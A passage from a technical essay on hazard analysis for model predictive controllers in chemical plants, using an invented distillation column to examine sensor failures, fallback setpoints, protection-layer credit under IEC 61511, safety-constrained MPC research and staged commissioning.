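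Dropping a variable can also leave the controller with variables that are hard to control separately. Qin and Badgwell recount a simulation of a catalytic cracker's regenerator in which the oxygen analyser fails. The two remaining temperatures respond to the controller's moves in almost the same way, so controlling them separately takes very large moves. One part of the software detected this and stopped controlling the less important temperature. With that part switched off, the controller's moves became erratic.

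Stopping the controller gives the lowest butane in the table, but it also ends pressure control. In hot weather, which adds 80 kPa, the column would stay at 1,000 kPa with the alarm sounding.

For this column, it might be better to keep the controller on but stop it from minimizing steam use. DMCplus lets each manipulated variable be set to either minimum cost or minimum movement. With steam set to minimum movement, the controller would leave it at 12 t/h unless pressure required a change. AspenTech's list does not suggest this use. In hot weather, the controller would still cut steam to 10.0 t/h to bring pressure back to the 950 kPa operator limit, because the butane limit no longer ranks above the pressure limit, and butane would reach 1.3%. To prevent this, the operator would have to raise the pressure limit to 980 kPa at the same time, which would leave steam at 11.2 t/h and butane at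 1.0%.

### Which variables are critical

A critical variable is one whose loss stops the controller. APMonitor's *CRITICAL*, a page from the manual of another control package, explains that the setting is meant to return control to the operator when a measurement fails. Both APMonitor and DMCplus treat every variable as noncritical by default, so the controller keeps running after losing a measurement unless someone has marked that variable as critical.

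Siemens recommends almost the opposite. It tells users to connect a signal that makes all the outputs follow the loops' present setpoints if any controlled variable goes bad or any basic loop leaves the controller's command. That seems reasonable for a controller with five controlled variables on a reactor that can run away, but a controller with fifty, each failing once a year, would stop about once a week. Qin and Badgwell include controlling as much of the plant as possible after a failure among the general objectives of predictive control, though they list it last.

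For each variable, the team can compare what happens if the controller keeps running without that variable and what happens if the controller stops. In the rows below, the starting flows are 12 t/h of steam and 50 t/h of reflux.

| What fails | If the controller continues | If the controller stops | Critical? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butane reading | Steam can fall to 8 t/h and butane reach 1.8% | Butane stays at 0.8% until something changes | Yes, unless the controller also stops saving steam |
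| Pressure reading | A rich feed can drive steam to 14 t/h and pressure to 970 kPa, or 1,050 in hot weather | Pressure stays at 920 kPa, or 1,000 in hot weather | Yes |
| Steam loop | Reflux can still lower butane by 0.2 points, but nothing controls pressure | Nothing controls either | No, but sound an alarm |
| Reflux loop | Steam still controls butane and pressure, unless they conflict | Nothing controls either | No |

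This comparison is an inference, not published practice. It gives a different answer from asking which variables are important. Steam is the controller's most useful manipulated variable, but stopping the controller when the steam loop fails would only remove the remaining control.

Marking a variable critical also restricts the operator. DMCplus treats a variable as unavailable if an operator has switched it off, so an operator who switched off the butane variable would turn off the whole controller. That is probably desirable for butane, but operators need to know it beforehand.

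### Loops that stop following

The controller also depends on the basic loops to carry out its moves. Gallestey, Lundh and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing System 800xA*, explain that a predictive controller on a separate server needs signals showing whether each loop will accept its setpoint and whether the loop's output has saturated, meaning that the valve can go no further. They work for the control-system supplier ABB and are presenting a product that connects these signals automatically, whereas engineers traditionally had to set them up one by one. The list of signals is still useful for a review.

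Suppose an operator puts the steam loop in manual at 12 t/h, and the controller doesn't receive the signal that reports this. The controller keeps lowering the setpoint it requests. Butane doesn't rise, because steam hasn't fallen, and the error correction again attributes the missing response to a favorable disturbance. After 40 minutes the request is down to 8 t/h, although the column hasn't changed. When the operator returns the loop to the controller, steam can fall by 4 t/h in one step. The rate limit doesn't prevent this, because the controller lowered its request gradually while the loop was in manual.

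In DMCplus, the loop status defaults to a value that permits the controller to move the setpoint. AspenTech warns that engineers may have to write a calculation to derive the real status if the base control system has no equivalent signal. The team should have someone put each loop in manual and confirm that the controller detects the change.

Valves near the end of their travel are easier to handle. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers typically add valve positions to the controller as extra controlled variables with high and low limits. The controller then adjusts other variables before a valve is fully open or shut.

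A sticking valve is harder to handle because the loop's status still shows as normal. In the interview with McMillan and Weiner, Darby says the cycling it causes can appear in several controlled variables. If one of them is at a limit, the controller passes the cycling on to several setpoints. Slower tuning usually doesn't cure this, and Darby would repair badly sticking valves before the step test, even if that delayed the project.

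### When the controller itself stops

A watchdog timer signals to the base control system that the controller has stopped. The controller resets the timer every cycle, and the timer runs out if the resets stop. DMCplus sets the timer to 2.5 times its control interval, so the timer for a controller that runs every minute runs out after 150 seconds without a reset. AspenTech strongly recommends a watchdog on every application, connected to an operator alarm.

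That delay is short for the column. An upset that adds 10 kPa a minute would raise pressure by 25 kPa before the alarm sounded. But the delay grows with the interval between controller runs. The predictive controller for Siemens' simulated plant runs every 1,640 seconds, so the same rule would give a delay of 68 minutes.

The basic loop can have its own timer. ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block*, a troubleshooting page from an instrument manual, describes a loop that switches from remote control to automatic if the host computer does not write a good setpoint within a "shed time". If the shed time is too low, the page recommends increasing it. That may prevent unwanted switches to automatic, but it also delays the loop's reaction to a dead controller, so the change is worth reviewing.

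A watchdog checks only that a program is running, so it would raise no alarm during the 40 minutes when the analyser was frozen. It may also miss a calculation that fails every cycle, which is why MathWorks' *Monitor optimization status to detect controller failures* shows engineers how to read the solver's status and switch to a backup control plan. If the link fails in one direction, so that readings stop arriving but the controller can still write, every input freezes at the same time while the controller keeps resetting the watchdog. To test both directions, the base control system can send a changing number that the controller must return.

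Some causes of losing the controller are unrelated to equipment. When DMCplus loses its valid licence, it starts a ten-day countdown, which AspenTech provides so that a plant can set an alarm on it. DMCplus also has a switch to ignore the one-hour jump when the clocks change. Without that switch, by the formula in the settings list, a controller that runs every minute would count 60 missed cycles when the clocks go forward. Few hazard teams would think of either cause, and either could stop or disturb several controllers on the same day.

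Control can be shed in stages. DMCplus allows a variable to be marked as critical only for the controller's participation in the optimiser above it. If that variable is lost, the controller disconnects from the optimiser but keeps working to its own limits. If the controller then fails too, the basic loops hold their setpoints in automatic. If a loop loses its flow reading, the operator has to set the valve by hand. For each step down, the team should ask what value the next layer will use. On the column, the steam flow could change by several tonnes an hour if its loop went back to a setpoint entered last month.

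### Whether to hold the last setpoint

The simplest fallback is to hold the last setpoint. This is less risky than what happened at the fired heater, where the loop held a valve opening, so nothing corrected the temperature. If the column's predictive controller stops, the steam loop still keeps the flow at its setpoint, but that setpoint may not be safe to hold.

*Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a Los Alamos National Laboratory standard, considers the loss of power, air and control signals to a loop. It excludes designs that keep the valve's last position after a failure, so it gives no guidance on holding. Choosing to open or close the valve instead is not always clearly safe either. For example, a steam valve that closes when it loses air protects the column against high pressure but sends more butane to the tank.

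The controller may also stop partway through a temporary move. Suppose an upset raises pressure by 110 kPa when steam is at 12 t/h. The controller cuts steam to 10 t/h in ten minutes, which brings pressure down to 980 kPa, and then fails. The upset passes and pressure settles at 870 kPa, which looks excellent on the screen, but steam is still at 10 t/h and butane is heading for 1.3%.

If the controller stops at its normal target of 10.4 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux, returning to the old settings of 12 t/h of steam and 50 t/h of reflux would restore some margin below the butane limit, but the order matters. If the operator raises reflux first, butane reaches 1.2% before the extra steam brings it down. If the operator raises steam first, butane falls to 0.6% and then rises to 0.8%. In hot weather, the old steam flow would also bring the pressure to 1,000 kPa.

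For this column, a better fallback is to raise steam from 10.4 to 11.2 t/h and leave reflux unchanged. Butane then settles at 0.8% and pressure at 900 kPa, or 980 kPa in hot weather. The base control system could make this change automatically when the watchdog times out, or the operator could make it by following an instruction. Either way, someone has to work out the numbers before start-up and again whenever the target changes. If the controller stops during an upset, the operator would still have to use judgement.

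Restarting the controller needs the same attention. Engineers call a handover "bumpless" if it causes no sudden change in the setpoint. MathWorks' *MPC Controller* describes a controller that keeps updating its estimates while it is off and passes the current setpoint to its output. If nobody connects that setpoint, the output stays at the value it had when the controller was switched off, which may be hours old.

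A smooth handover can still weaken a protective limit. DMCplus has an option to move operator limits to the present values when the controller is switched on, similar to its option for when an optimiser disconnects. Suppose the operators had set a minimum steam flow of 11 t/h to protect the tank, and someone later cut the flow to 10 t/h by hand. Switching the controller on would then lower the minimum to 10 t/h, without a bump and possibly without anyone noticing.

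### What the operator sees and how long remains

During the frozen-analyser fault, a basic screen would show the controller on, butane at 0.8% and no alarms. The steam trend would be the only sign of trouble. Darby recommends showing operators the active constraints and the past and future trends of the predictions. Darby also says that engineers should investigate when a controller starts working against a new set of constraints, because an instrument may be at fault. Steam reaching its 8 t/h minimum would be such a change. AspenTech recommends displaying each variable's status, which would show that the controller was using a predicted butane value rather than a measured one.

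According to HSE, an alarm should show what has happened, which part of the plant is affected, what to do and how urgent it is. "Butane reading bad" does not meet that standard, because the operator still has to work out that steam is the danger. The alarms below are inferred from the column's figures.

| Alarm | State of the column | Time remaining | Operator's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
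| Butane error correction above 0.2 | True butane may be 1.0% | None | Stop steam cuts and take a sample |
| Butane reading frozen for 20 minutes | True butane may be 1.3% | Over the limit for 12 minutes already | Raise steam to 12 t/h and take a sample |
| Controller stopped at its normal target | Butane at 1.0% | None if the feed turns richer | Raise steam to 11.2 t/h |
| Pressure reading lost at 920 kPa | Pressure unknown to the controller | 8 minutes to the pressure alarm and 18 to the trip, in an upset of 10 kPa a minute | Watch another pressure gauge and be ready to cut steam |

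The last row assumes that the alarm and the trip have their own sensors.

The freeze test stops the rise in butane but does not bring butane back down. If the controller stops after 20 minutes, steam stays at 10 t/h and the product stays at 1.3%, perhaps until the next daily sample. If the operator acts at once and raises steam by 0.2 t/h a minute, butane is back at 1.0% six minutes later, after 18 minutes in all over the limit. The base control system could shorten that time by storing the steam flow from before the reading froze and offering it as the value to return to.

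If the link to the controller fails, every reading it uses could go bad in the same minute, and a separate alarm for each would make the most important one hard to spot. HSE suggests grouping alarms and suppressing the lesser ones to avoid such a flood. For the column, one alarm would be enough, with a message that the controller has stopped and steam needs to go to 11.2 t/h. The engineer could see the list of failed readings on a screen.

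## Whether the controller may count as a safeguard

When pressure in the column starts to rise, a predictive controller that is working properly cuts steam before any alarm sounds. An engineer estimating how often the relief valve will open might reasonably take this into account. But the same controller can also cause the rise, for instance by acting on a frozen pressure reading.

### Layer of protection analysis

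The usual tool for such an estimate is layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes one cause and one accident, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

```
accidents a year = starting events a year × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ
```

The figures are orders of magnitude, and multiplying them works only if the safeguards are independent of one another and of the starting event. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, call independence the most important rule. When safeguards are not independent, they tell analysts to use a fault tree or event tree, which can represent shared parts. Bridges and Dowell, who led the writing of the method's 2001 textbook, expected analysts to use the method on 1 to 5% of the scenarios from a hazard review, but some of their clients now insist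 on it for all of them.

The invented column's controller could not raise the pressure to 1,200 kPa, where the relief valve opens. It could affect pressure only through steam, and the 14 t/h clamp on steam limits the pressure to 970 kPa, or 1,050 kPa in hot weather. Suppose the plant later lets the controller also adjust the condenser's cooling water to save pumping costs. A partial loss of cooling would add 300 kPa over half an hour, taking the pressure from 920 kPa to above the relief valve's setting. A pump failure could cause this loss, and so could a frozen pressure reading, because the controller would keep cutting the cooling, just as it kept cutting steam when the butane reading froze.

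Each of these starting events happens once a decade. The controller fails to stop the rise one time in ten. The operator, who responds to the alarm by closing a separate steam valve by hand, also fails one time in ten. The trip fails one time in a hundred.

| Starting event | Controller | Alarm response | Trip | Relief valve opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 a year |
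| Controller cuts the cooling | No credit | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 a year |
| Controller cuts the cooling, and the alarm reads the same frozen transmitter | No credit | No credit | 0.01 | 0.001 a year |

A single shared transmitter makes the accident a hundred times more frequent than it would be after a pump failure. If the trip also used that transmitter, the accident frequency would be 0.1 per year.

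### The cap on credit

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, limits how much credit a control system can be given as a safeguard. Its publisher still lists the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The standard defines a "basic process control system" as one that uses signals from the plant, other computers and operators to keep the process running as intended, without performing a safety instrumented function. A predictive controller and the base control system below it both seem to fit that definition, so the limits probably apply to the two together.

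A plant may claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for a safeguard in such a system, which means assuming that the safeguard fails at least one time in ten. To claim more, the plant has to design and manage the system to the full standard. The control system may supply two safeguards against a starting event it did not cause, but only one against an event it did cause. Each safeguard must be separate enough from the starting event, and from any other safeguard, to support the claimed risk reduction.

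Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, explains the count in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. A fired heater can overheat if its flow control loop fails. The control system might then sound a high-temperature alarm and turn the fuel down to a minimum flame. Counting the failed loop, the control system would have three roles, one more than allowed, so the analyst may credit either the alarm or the minimum flame. On the column, the controller and the alarm fill the two allowed roles after a pump failure. If the controller caused the event, that counts as one role and the alarm fills the other.

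The experts disagree about how much hardware two safeguards may share. Marszal wants separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, but would let them share a central processor. Bridges and colleagues require separate processors too, and allow only a common backplane, the board that the cards plug into. A short calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each safeguard fails one time in ten overall, and c is the probability that the part they share has failed:

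```
r         = (0.1 − c) / (1 − c)
both fail = c + (1 − c) × r²
```

Here r is the probability that the unshared parts of one safeguard fail. If the shared part is a processor that fails one time in a thousand, both safeguards fail with probability 0.011, close to the 0.01 that the analyst assumed. If it is a transmitter responsible for half of each safeguard's failures, c is 0.05 and both safeguards fail with probability 0.053. The pair then reduces risk by a factor of 19, not 100. So it may be tolerable to share a very reliable processor, but not a transmitter. A predictive controller usually acts through the same base control system that runs the alarms, so under the stricter rule the plant could credit both the controller and the alarms only if it moved one of them to other hardware.

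The standard sets the same minimum rate as HSE for failures of an ordinary control system that count as starting events, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal concedes that this is pessimistic for a single loop, since a plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year. He defends it because people often change control loops, or leave them in manual, without any formal review. For a predictive controller, the figure could be too low. If the failure of any one of five inputs could cause the same accident, and each input failed at a rate of 0.1 a year, the total would be 0.5 a year.

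### What the controller would have to show

A predictive controller may have trouble qualifying for even a factor of 10. Bridges and colleagues insist that a safeguard's failure probability cover everything that could disable it, including valves and bypasses left in the wrong position. Their example is the relief valve. Several companies found that the relief valves themselves had a 0.1 to 2% probability of failure, while staff had left an isolation valve closed 1 to 4% of the time, despite tags meant to keep it open.

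The equivalent for a predictive controller is the operator's off switch. A controller that is off for 10% of the year uses up its whole allowance even if nothing breaks. Time with pinched limits also counts against the allowance, because the controller then has almost no way to lower the pressure.

The controller must also be able to stop the accident on its own. After the pump failure, it can cut steam from 12 to 8 t/h, which takes 20 minutes at its rate limit and removes 100 kPa. If the alarm and trip both failed, the pressure would peak at 1,120 kPa, below the relief valve. A loss of cooling that added 400 kPa would bring the pressure to 1,220 kPa, so the controller would get no credit as a safeguard against it. Even when the controller succeeds, butane in the bottom product settles at 1.6% with steam at 8 t/h and reflux at its minimum, so protecting the column sends vapour to the tank.

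The predictive controller is also harder to test. An instrument technician can test the fired heater's minimum flame by simulating a low flow and watching the fuel valve. One successful test of the predictive controller's response to high pressure proves less, because that response depends on its weights, its ranking and which other limits are active at the time.

### Safety constraints inside the controller

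Some researchers think predictive control could do much more for safety if engineers gave it a direct measure of danger. In *Operational Safety of Chemical Processes via Safe Model Predictive Control*, Albalawi, Durand and Christofides argue that ordinary control loops cannot account for interactions between variables, which can cause unneeded alarms and shutdowns. They would replace the loops in the lowest layer with a predictive controller that has safety constraints, and keep the alarms and relief valves independent.

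Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, start from a HAZOP. They simulated a 3,000-litre reactor that makes polystyrene and can run away if it gets too hot. Three deviations raised its temperature: hotter feed, more concentrated initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction) and warmer coolant. The researchers turned these findings into a constraint on a single index:

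```
200·(T / 323.5)² + 100·(Tc / 305.2)² + 25·(η / 3.89)² ≤ 320
```

T is the reactor temperature and Tc the coolant temperature, both in kelvin, and η is the product's viscosity. Each is divided by its normal value. When the feed warmed from 330 to 334 K, the reactor reached about 331.5 K without the controller and 321 K with it. When the coolant warmed from 295 to 301 K, the reactor reached about 331 K without the controller and 323.5 K with it. With a stronger initiator, the controlled reactor warmed only from 321.4 to 322.5 K.

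These results show only that control is better than no control. Marques and Alvarez did not run the same controller without the constraint, so the constraint's own contribution is unknown. They also put the constraint in the optimiser above the controller, and that optimiser might run once an hour. With everything at its normal value, the index is 200 + 100 + 25 = 325, which is over the limit of 320. The constraint would therefore push the reactor away from its normal state before anything went wrong, which may explain part of the lower temperatures.

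Christofides' group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has done the most work on such indices. Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, simulated a drum that separates light hydrocarbons into vapour and liquid at 10 bar and 25 °C. The controller could adjust only the heat supplied to the feed. Its "Safeness Index" counts rises above normal and ignores falls:

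```
S = 1000·(temperature rise / 25)² + 3000·(pressure rise / 10)²
```

The relief valve opens at 10.5 bar. At that pressure, S is 7.5 if the temperature is normal. Garcia set the limit on S at 6 to leave a margin. Garcia then partly closed the vapour outlet, which had been 50% open.

| Vapour outlet closes to | Index | Relief valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | Stays below 6 | Stays shut |
| 35% | Above 6 for a few seconds | Stays shut, with the heat cut to zero |
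| 10% | Quickly passes 6 | Opens |

The controller prevented an unnecessary opening of the relief valve when the disturbance was moderate but could not when it was large, and the result is useful because it includes that failure. In a second simulation, of part of an ammonia plant, a catalyst lost 90% of its activity in five minutes and a downstream reactor's outlet warmed by more than 80 °C. The index helped the controller bring the outlet to a lower temperature.

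Albalawi and colleagues take a more theoretical approach. They use a function V that measures how far the plant is from its normal state, and a bound ρ that shrinks toward a safe value:

```
V(x) ≤ ρ(t)
dρ/dt = K·(ρ_safe − ρ)
```

The controller chooses K along with its moves and incurs a penalty for as long as ρ differs from the safe value. It therefore picks the fastest return to safety that the valves allow. The conference abstract *Safety-Based Model Predictive Control with Data-Based Determination of Safety Level Sets*, which covers this method, reports the comparison that Marques and Alvarez left out. In simulation, the controller with safety constraints reached the safe region sooner than the same type of controller without them.

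Recent work has continued in simulation and small case studies. *Integrating Dynamic Risk Assessment with Explicit Model Predictive Control via Chance-Constrained Programming* (Akundi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the safety limits as new data change the estimated risk, and tests this on the level in a tank. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) puts an AI reasoning model in charge of handling abnormal situations in a simulated chemical plant. Separate interlocks still halt the plant if it reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C.

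### Objections and replies

A constraint inside the controller depends on the same readings as the rest of the controller. In Garcia's drum, the index limit of 6 corresponds to 10.45 bar at normal temperature. If the pressure sensor read 0.06 bar low, the index would still appear to be within its limit when the relief valve opened. Garcia lists a broken pressure sensor among the faults the relief valve protects against, but simulated only the closing outlet. Marques and Alvarez left causes out of their HAZOP. Albalawi and colleagues argue that a controller with a model may cope with some sensor and valve faults that defeat ordinary loops. They may be right, but in the case of the frozen butane analyser, the model helped to hide the fault.

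Another difficulty is that no set of moves may satisfy the constraint. Garcia's answer is to make it soft, with a penalty that grows steeply near the limit:

```
penalty at each step = 90·e^(−1.6·y),   where y is at most 6 − S
```

The penalty is at least 0.006 when the index is zero, 90 at the limit, and 446 one point over it. The index can still exceed the limit, as it did with the outlet at 35%. Albalawi and colleagues prove that their controller reaches the safe region under stated conditions, including bounded disturbances, but acknowledge that the guarantee can lapse when the safe region moves somewhere the controller isn't certain to reach. The control problem may then have no solution if the constraint is hard, and a soft constraint may not bring the plant into the region. *Safe Model Predictive Control Formulations Ensuring Process Operational Safety* also warns that the calculation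 may take longer than the interval between control cycles, and proposes dividing it among several controllers.

*Model-Predictive Safety System for Predictive Detection of Operation Hazards* describes a design that avoids some of this because it does not intervene in control. It uses a model only to raise an alarm when no controller could keep the process safe. On the column, such an alarm would be valuable for the 400 kPa upset, provided it had its own pressure transmitter.

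None of these studies reports a trial on an operating plant. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* (2019) comes closest. It simulates the refinery unit that exploded at Torrance, California, in 2015, and partially validates its model against data from the CSB's investigation. A simulation can show that a controller would respond well to a given disturbance, but not how often the controller will be switched off, badly configured or given misleading data when that disturbance arrives. A failure probability of 0.1 has to cover those cases.

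### A rule for the review team

The safest rule is to count the predictive controller as a possible initiating event for every hazard it can affect, with an assumed frequency of at least 0.1 per year, and to give it no credit as a safeguard. This rule is an inference from the standard and the research, not published practice.

The rule against counting the controller as a safeguard makes less difference than it appears to. If the controller is counted, the column's relief valve opens an estimated 0.00001 times a year because of pump failures and 0.0001 times because of the controller, a total of 0.00011, assuming that the alarm has its own transmitter. If the controller isn't counted, the total is 0.0002. Counting it lowers the estimate by less than half, because the controller can't prevent the accidents that it causes.

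A plant that needs the extra factor of 10 after a pump failure could get it from a simpler function in the base control system, one that shuts off the steam when a separate transmitter reads 1,000 kPa. This function would need its own valve and regular tests, like the fired heater's minimum flame. It would not help when the controller caused the event, because the alarm already takes the one place that the standard allows. In that case, any further reduction has to come from the trip or from a clamp that limits how far the controller can cut the cooling.

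A team could make an exception if the plant had records showing that the controller was on, free to move and effective in well over 90% of real upsets, and if it shared no sensor or valve with the other safeguards. Few plants are likely to think one factor of 10 is worth that much work.

The result is much worse for butane than for pressure. A frozen analyser, at a frequency of 0.1 per year, leads to 1.8% butane within 40 minutes, and the daily laboratory sample may come many hours too late to be credited as a safeguard. Vapour would therefore occur at the tank about once a decade. A second butane measurement, with an alarm that tells the operator to send the product to another tank, could reduce this to once a century.

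## Commissioning the controller and keeping the review valid

The second butane measurement is useful only if it works before the controller starts pushing butane to its limit. Each action from the review therefore needs a deadline tied to a stage of the start-up.

In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou divide a typical project into a pretest and preliminary design, the plant test, model and controller development, and commissioning and training. The table below splits these into smaller stages. The order of work is documented practice, but no published source appears to specify who may stop each stage or which hazard action the stage depends on, so the last two columns are inferences.

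| Stage | What to check | Who may stop it | Review action to close first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step test | Planned moves keep butane and pressure within limits | Panel operator | Limits on each test move, from the coarse study |
| Model check | Signs, sizes and mass balance | Process engineer | A written reason for every effect left out |
| Simulation | Response to false readings and conflicting limits | Control engineer | A list of other controllers that affect the column |
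| Outputs disconnected | Forecasts against readings, watchdog, loop status | Control engineer or panel operator | Order of the pressure and butane limits |
| One variable closed | Size and direction of real moves | Panel operator | Conflict with the feed heater's controller |
| Limits widened | Worst result that the new limits allow | Panel operator or process engineer | Detection of a frozen butane reading |
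| Handover | Training, documents and support | Operations manager | Everything else, or an owner and date for it |

The full control HAZOP fits between simulation and the first connection to the plant, and someone has to book it early. *MPC in Statoil* (Strand and Sagli, 2003) reports that the Norwegian oil company normally took about a week to identify the model for a medium-sized controller, and that two weeks were normally enough from the start of testing until the controller ran well. That leaves about a week for everything else, including the hazard meeting.

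### The step test

A step test is itself a hazard, because small moves produce poor models and the test therefore needs large ones. Darby and colleagues aim for a response at least six times as large as the noise. If noise shifts the invented column's butane reading by 0.03 points, a useful step has to change butane by at least 0.18 points, which takes 0.72 t/h of steam or 9 t/h of reflux.

Starting from 12 t/h of steam and 50 t/h of reflux, a steam cut of that size raises butane to 0.98%, and a slightly richer feed would put it over the limit. Raising steam instead gives a response of the same size and lowers butane. It also raises pressure to 938 kPa, which is acceptable in cool weather, but on a hot day the pressure would reach 1,018 kPa, above the alarm. In *Automated closed loop step testing of process units*, a patent assigned to the software company AspenTech, Harmse also suggests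 choosing the safe direction for test pulses in advance.

Testing only on the safe side gives less information about the process near 1.0% butane, where this controller will spend most of its time. Darby told McMillan and Weiner that engineers need to test near the expected constraints as well as at the normal operating point. One compromise is a second, shorter test that starts at 10.6 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux, where butane is 0.95%, and only raises steam.

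The instruments need attention before any of this. Darby and colleagues recommend repairing a valve if it sticks by more than about 2%. AIChE's article on instruments describes how a badly calibrated level transmitter can keep reading 20% while the real level falls, which is dangerous when someone is deliberately changing the flows.

Harmse explains that frequent corrections for outside disturbances make the model less accurate, and Darby and colleagues warn against ending a test too early. Both are right about the model, so the test engineer has reasons to delay stopping a test. The panel operator should therefore decide when to stop, using figures agreed beforehand, such as 1.0% butane or 950 kPa.

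Harmse notes that project teams often supervise step tests around the clock to keep the plant within its safety limits. In the patent, a rough predictive controller makes the test moves instead and holds back any step that would break a limit. The rough model must have the right signs, and if its gains are uncertain, Harmse considers it safer to guess high than low. For example, suppose the test may raise butane by 0.1 points toward its limit. If the model's gain from steam to butane is half the true value, the controller cuts steam by 0.8 t/h and butane rises by 0.2 points. If the gain is twice the true value, the controller cuts steam by 0.2 t/h and butane rises by 0.05 points.

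According to Chemical Processing's *Air Separation Unit Gets Fast Fix*, the gas company BOC found that closed-loop testing caused fewer disturbances and needed less operator intervention. But modelling, testing, integration and commissioning overlapped at the busiest point, which leaves no obvious moment for a hazard meeting. A plant that tests this way has a predictive controller writing to its setpoints from the first day. It would be safer to hold the full study before the test, using the rough model, and to check the conclusions against the final model.

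Some plants cannot tolerate a step test. *Step-Test Free Apc Implementation Using Dynamic Simulation* (2006) describes how engineers at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden instead used a physical simulation to design the controller for a column that separates propylene from propane.

### Checking the model before it touches the plant

A computer can fit a model that matches the data but is physically impossible. Boder recommends checking that the model's changes in mass flow into and out of the unit balance, because meter errors can make them disagree. Suppose the invented column makes 100 t/h of bottom product, and one more tonne per hour of steam lowers the butane content of that product by 0.25 percentage points. About 0.25 t/h of butane then has to leave at the top instead. If the fitted model shows the top product rising by only 0.1 t/h, a meter or a model gain is wrong.

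A small false effect in the model can do as much harm as a real effect of the wrong size. Darby and colleagues warn that the controller may exploit a degree of freedom that exists only in the model, usually when its stronger variables are unavailable. Suppose noise in the test data suggests that each extra t/h of reflux lowers pressure by 0.5 kPa, when it actually has no effect. On a hot day, with pressure above 980 kPa and the steam loop in manual, the controller would raise reflux from 40 to 60 t/h to get a predicted pressure drop of 10 kPa. Pressure would not change, and butane would rise by 0.4 points.

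Statoil's engineers deleted effects from the model that were too small for the controller to use. Strand and Sagli add that the engineers also left out some clear effects, for reasons such as operator acceptance or stability. This may be good control practice, but the controller cannot predict effects that are missing from its model. Without the link from steam to pressure, for example, it would keep adding steam to correct butane without forecasting the rise in pressure. The hazard team therefore needs a list of every deleted effect as well as the gain matrix.

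The next step is to test the controller in simulation. At Statoil, engineers could turn a controller's configuration into a simulated application in about a minute and do most of the tuning there. Such a simulation would normally reuse the controller's own model, so it can't reveal errors in that model. The engineer therefore has to give the simulated column different gains and then replay the faults from the worksheet. EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, varied the gain and time lag when it tested a predictive controller for steam temperature, and judged the results adequate. It had not yet verified that the controller could take over from another one, which is a test worth completing before start-up.

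### From disconnected outputs to full limits

While its outputs are disconnected, the controller reads the real plant and calculates moves but does not send them. The control engineer can compare its forecasts with what the plant does, stop the program to test the watchdog and put each loop in manual to test its status signal. Strand gives an example from the Mongstad refinery in *MPC in Statoil*, a 2013 lecture with the same title as the earlier paper. An optimiser for the catalytic cracker ran in advisory mode from December 2011 to April 2012 before it took control. An earlier version had never run in closed loop, partly because of discrepancies in its model.

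This stage can't show the cumulative effect of a series of moves. If the butane analyser froze, the disconnected controller would calculate a steam cut of 0.1 t/h every minute, but the actual flow would stay at 12 t/h. Each cut would look harmless, and nobody would see the effect of making forty in a row.

Strand and Sagli then close the loops gradually, and Strand recommends trying different combinations of constraints along the way. Narrow limits restrict how much damage a mistake can do at each step. The figures below are based on assuming the worst combination of setpoints in ordinary weather.

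| Step | Steam | Reflux | Highest butane | Highest pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.8 to 12.2 t/h | Operator holds 50 t/h | 0.85% | 925 kPa |
| 2 | 11.4 to 12.6 t/h | Operator holds 50 t/h | 0.95% | 935 kPa |
| 3 | 11.4 to 12.6 t/h | 48 to 52 t/h | 0.99% | 935 kPa |
| 4 | 10.4 to 12.6 t/h | 40 to 50 t/h | 1.20% | 935 kPa |
| 5 | 8 to 14 t/h | 40 to 60 t/h | 2.00% | 970 kPa |

Through step 3, the limits alone keep butane below 1.0%, whatever the controller or the analyser does. From step 4 onwards, the tank depends on a correct butane reading. The freeze test, the second measurement and its alarm therefore have to be working before step 4, even if the earlier steps went perfectly.

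The narrow limits are a hazard in hot weather because, with steam held at or above 11.4 t/h, the controller can't bring pressure below 985 kPa. The operator must be ready to take over. Starting in cool weather avoids this hazard but leaves the hot-weather conflict untested. Darby and colleagues point out that some constraints appear only at certain times of year, while commissioning usually takes two to three weeks. The handover document should list the combinations of constraints that nobody has seen yet, and an engineer should attend on the first hot day.

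The model may also change during these weeks. Darby and colleagues estimate that work on the models takes up 50 to 70% of the commissioning effort, as engineers replace some models and adjust the gains of others, so the gain matrix that the hazard team studied could be out of date before handover. A workable rule, which is again an inference, is for the control engineer to record every adjustment and call the hazard team back if any effect in the matrix appears, disappears or changes direction.

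### Training every shift

Statoil preferred to train operators before the step test and again when the complete controller was running. Strand and Sagli saw a great advantage in having an experienced operator work on the project full time, and that operator could then teach the others.

Boder recommends that the commissioning engineer keep a list of every operator and shift. Operators returning from long leave and outside operators covering the panel for a night are the most likely to miss the training. Boder also recommends holding the sessions at the panel, supplemented by a day of classroom simulation. For the column, each operator should practise handling a frozen analyser and a controller failure, and raising steam before reflux when restoring the butane margin.

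Operators' skills fade after training. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", one of which is that automation takes away operators' practice but leaves them to step in when control is hardest. There appears to be no published schedule of manual practice for predictive controllers. A plant could have each shift run the column by hand for twelve hours a year. Steam use would return from 10.4 to 12 t/h during those hours, adding about 19 tonnes per session. With four shifts, the controller would be off for 48 hours, or about 0.5% of the year. A simulator is cheaper and can include faults that nobody would create on the real column.

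Operators also lose familiarity with a controller that has been off for months, and its model and limits may be out of date. It seems sensible to restart such a controller with its outputs disconnected and then repeat the steps in the table.

### How controllers decay

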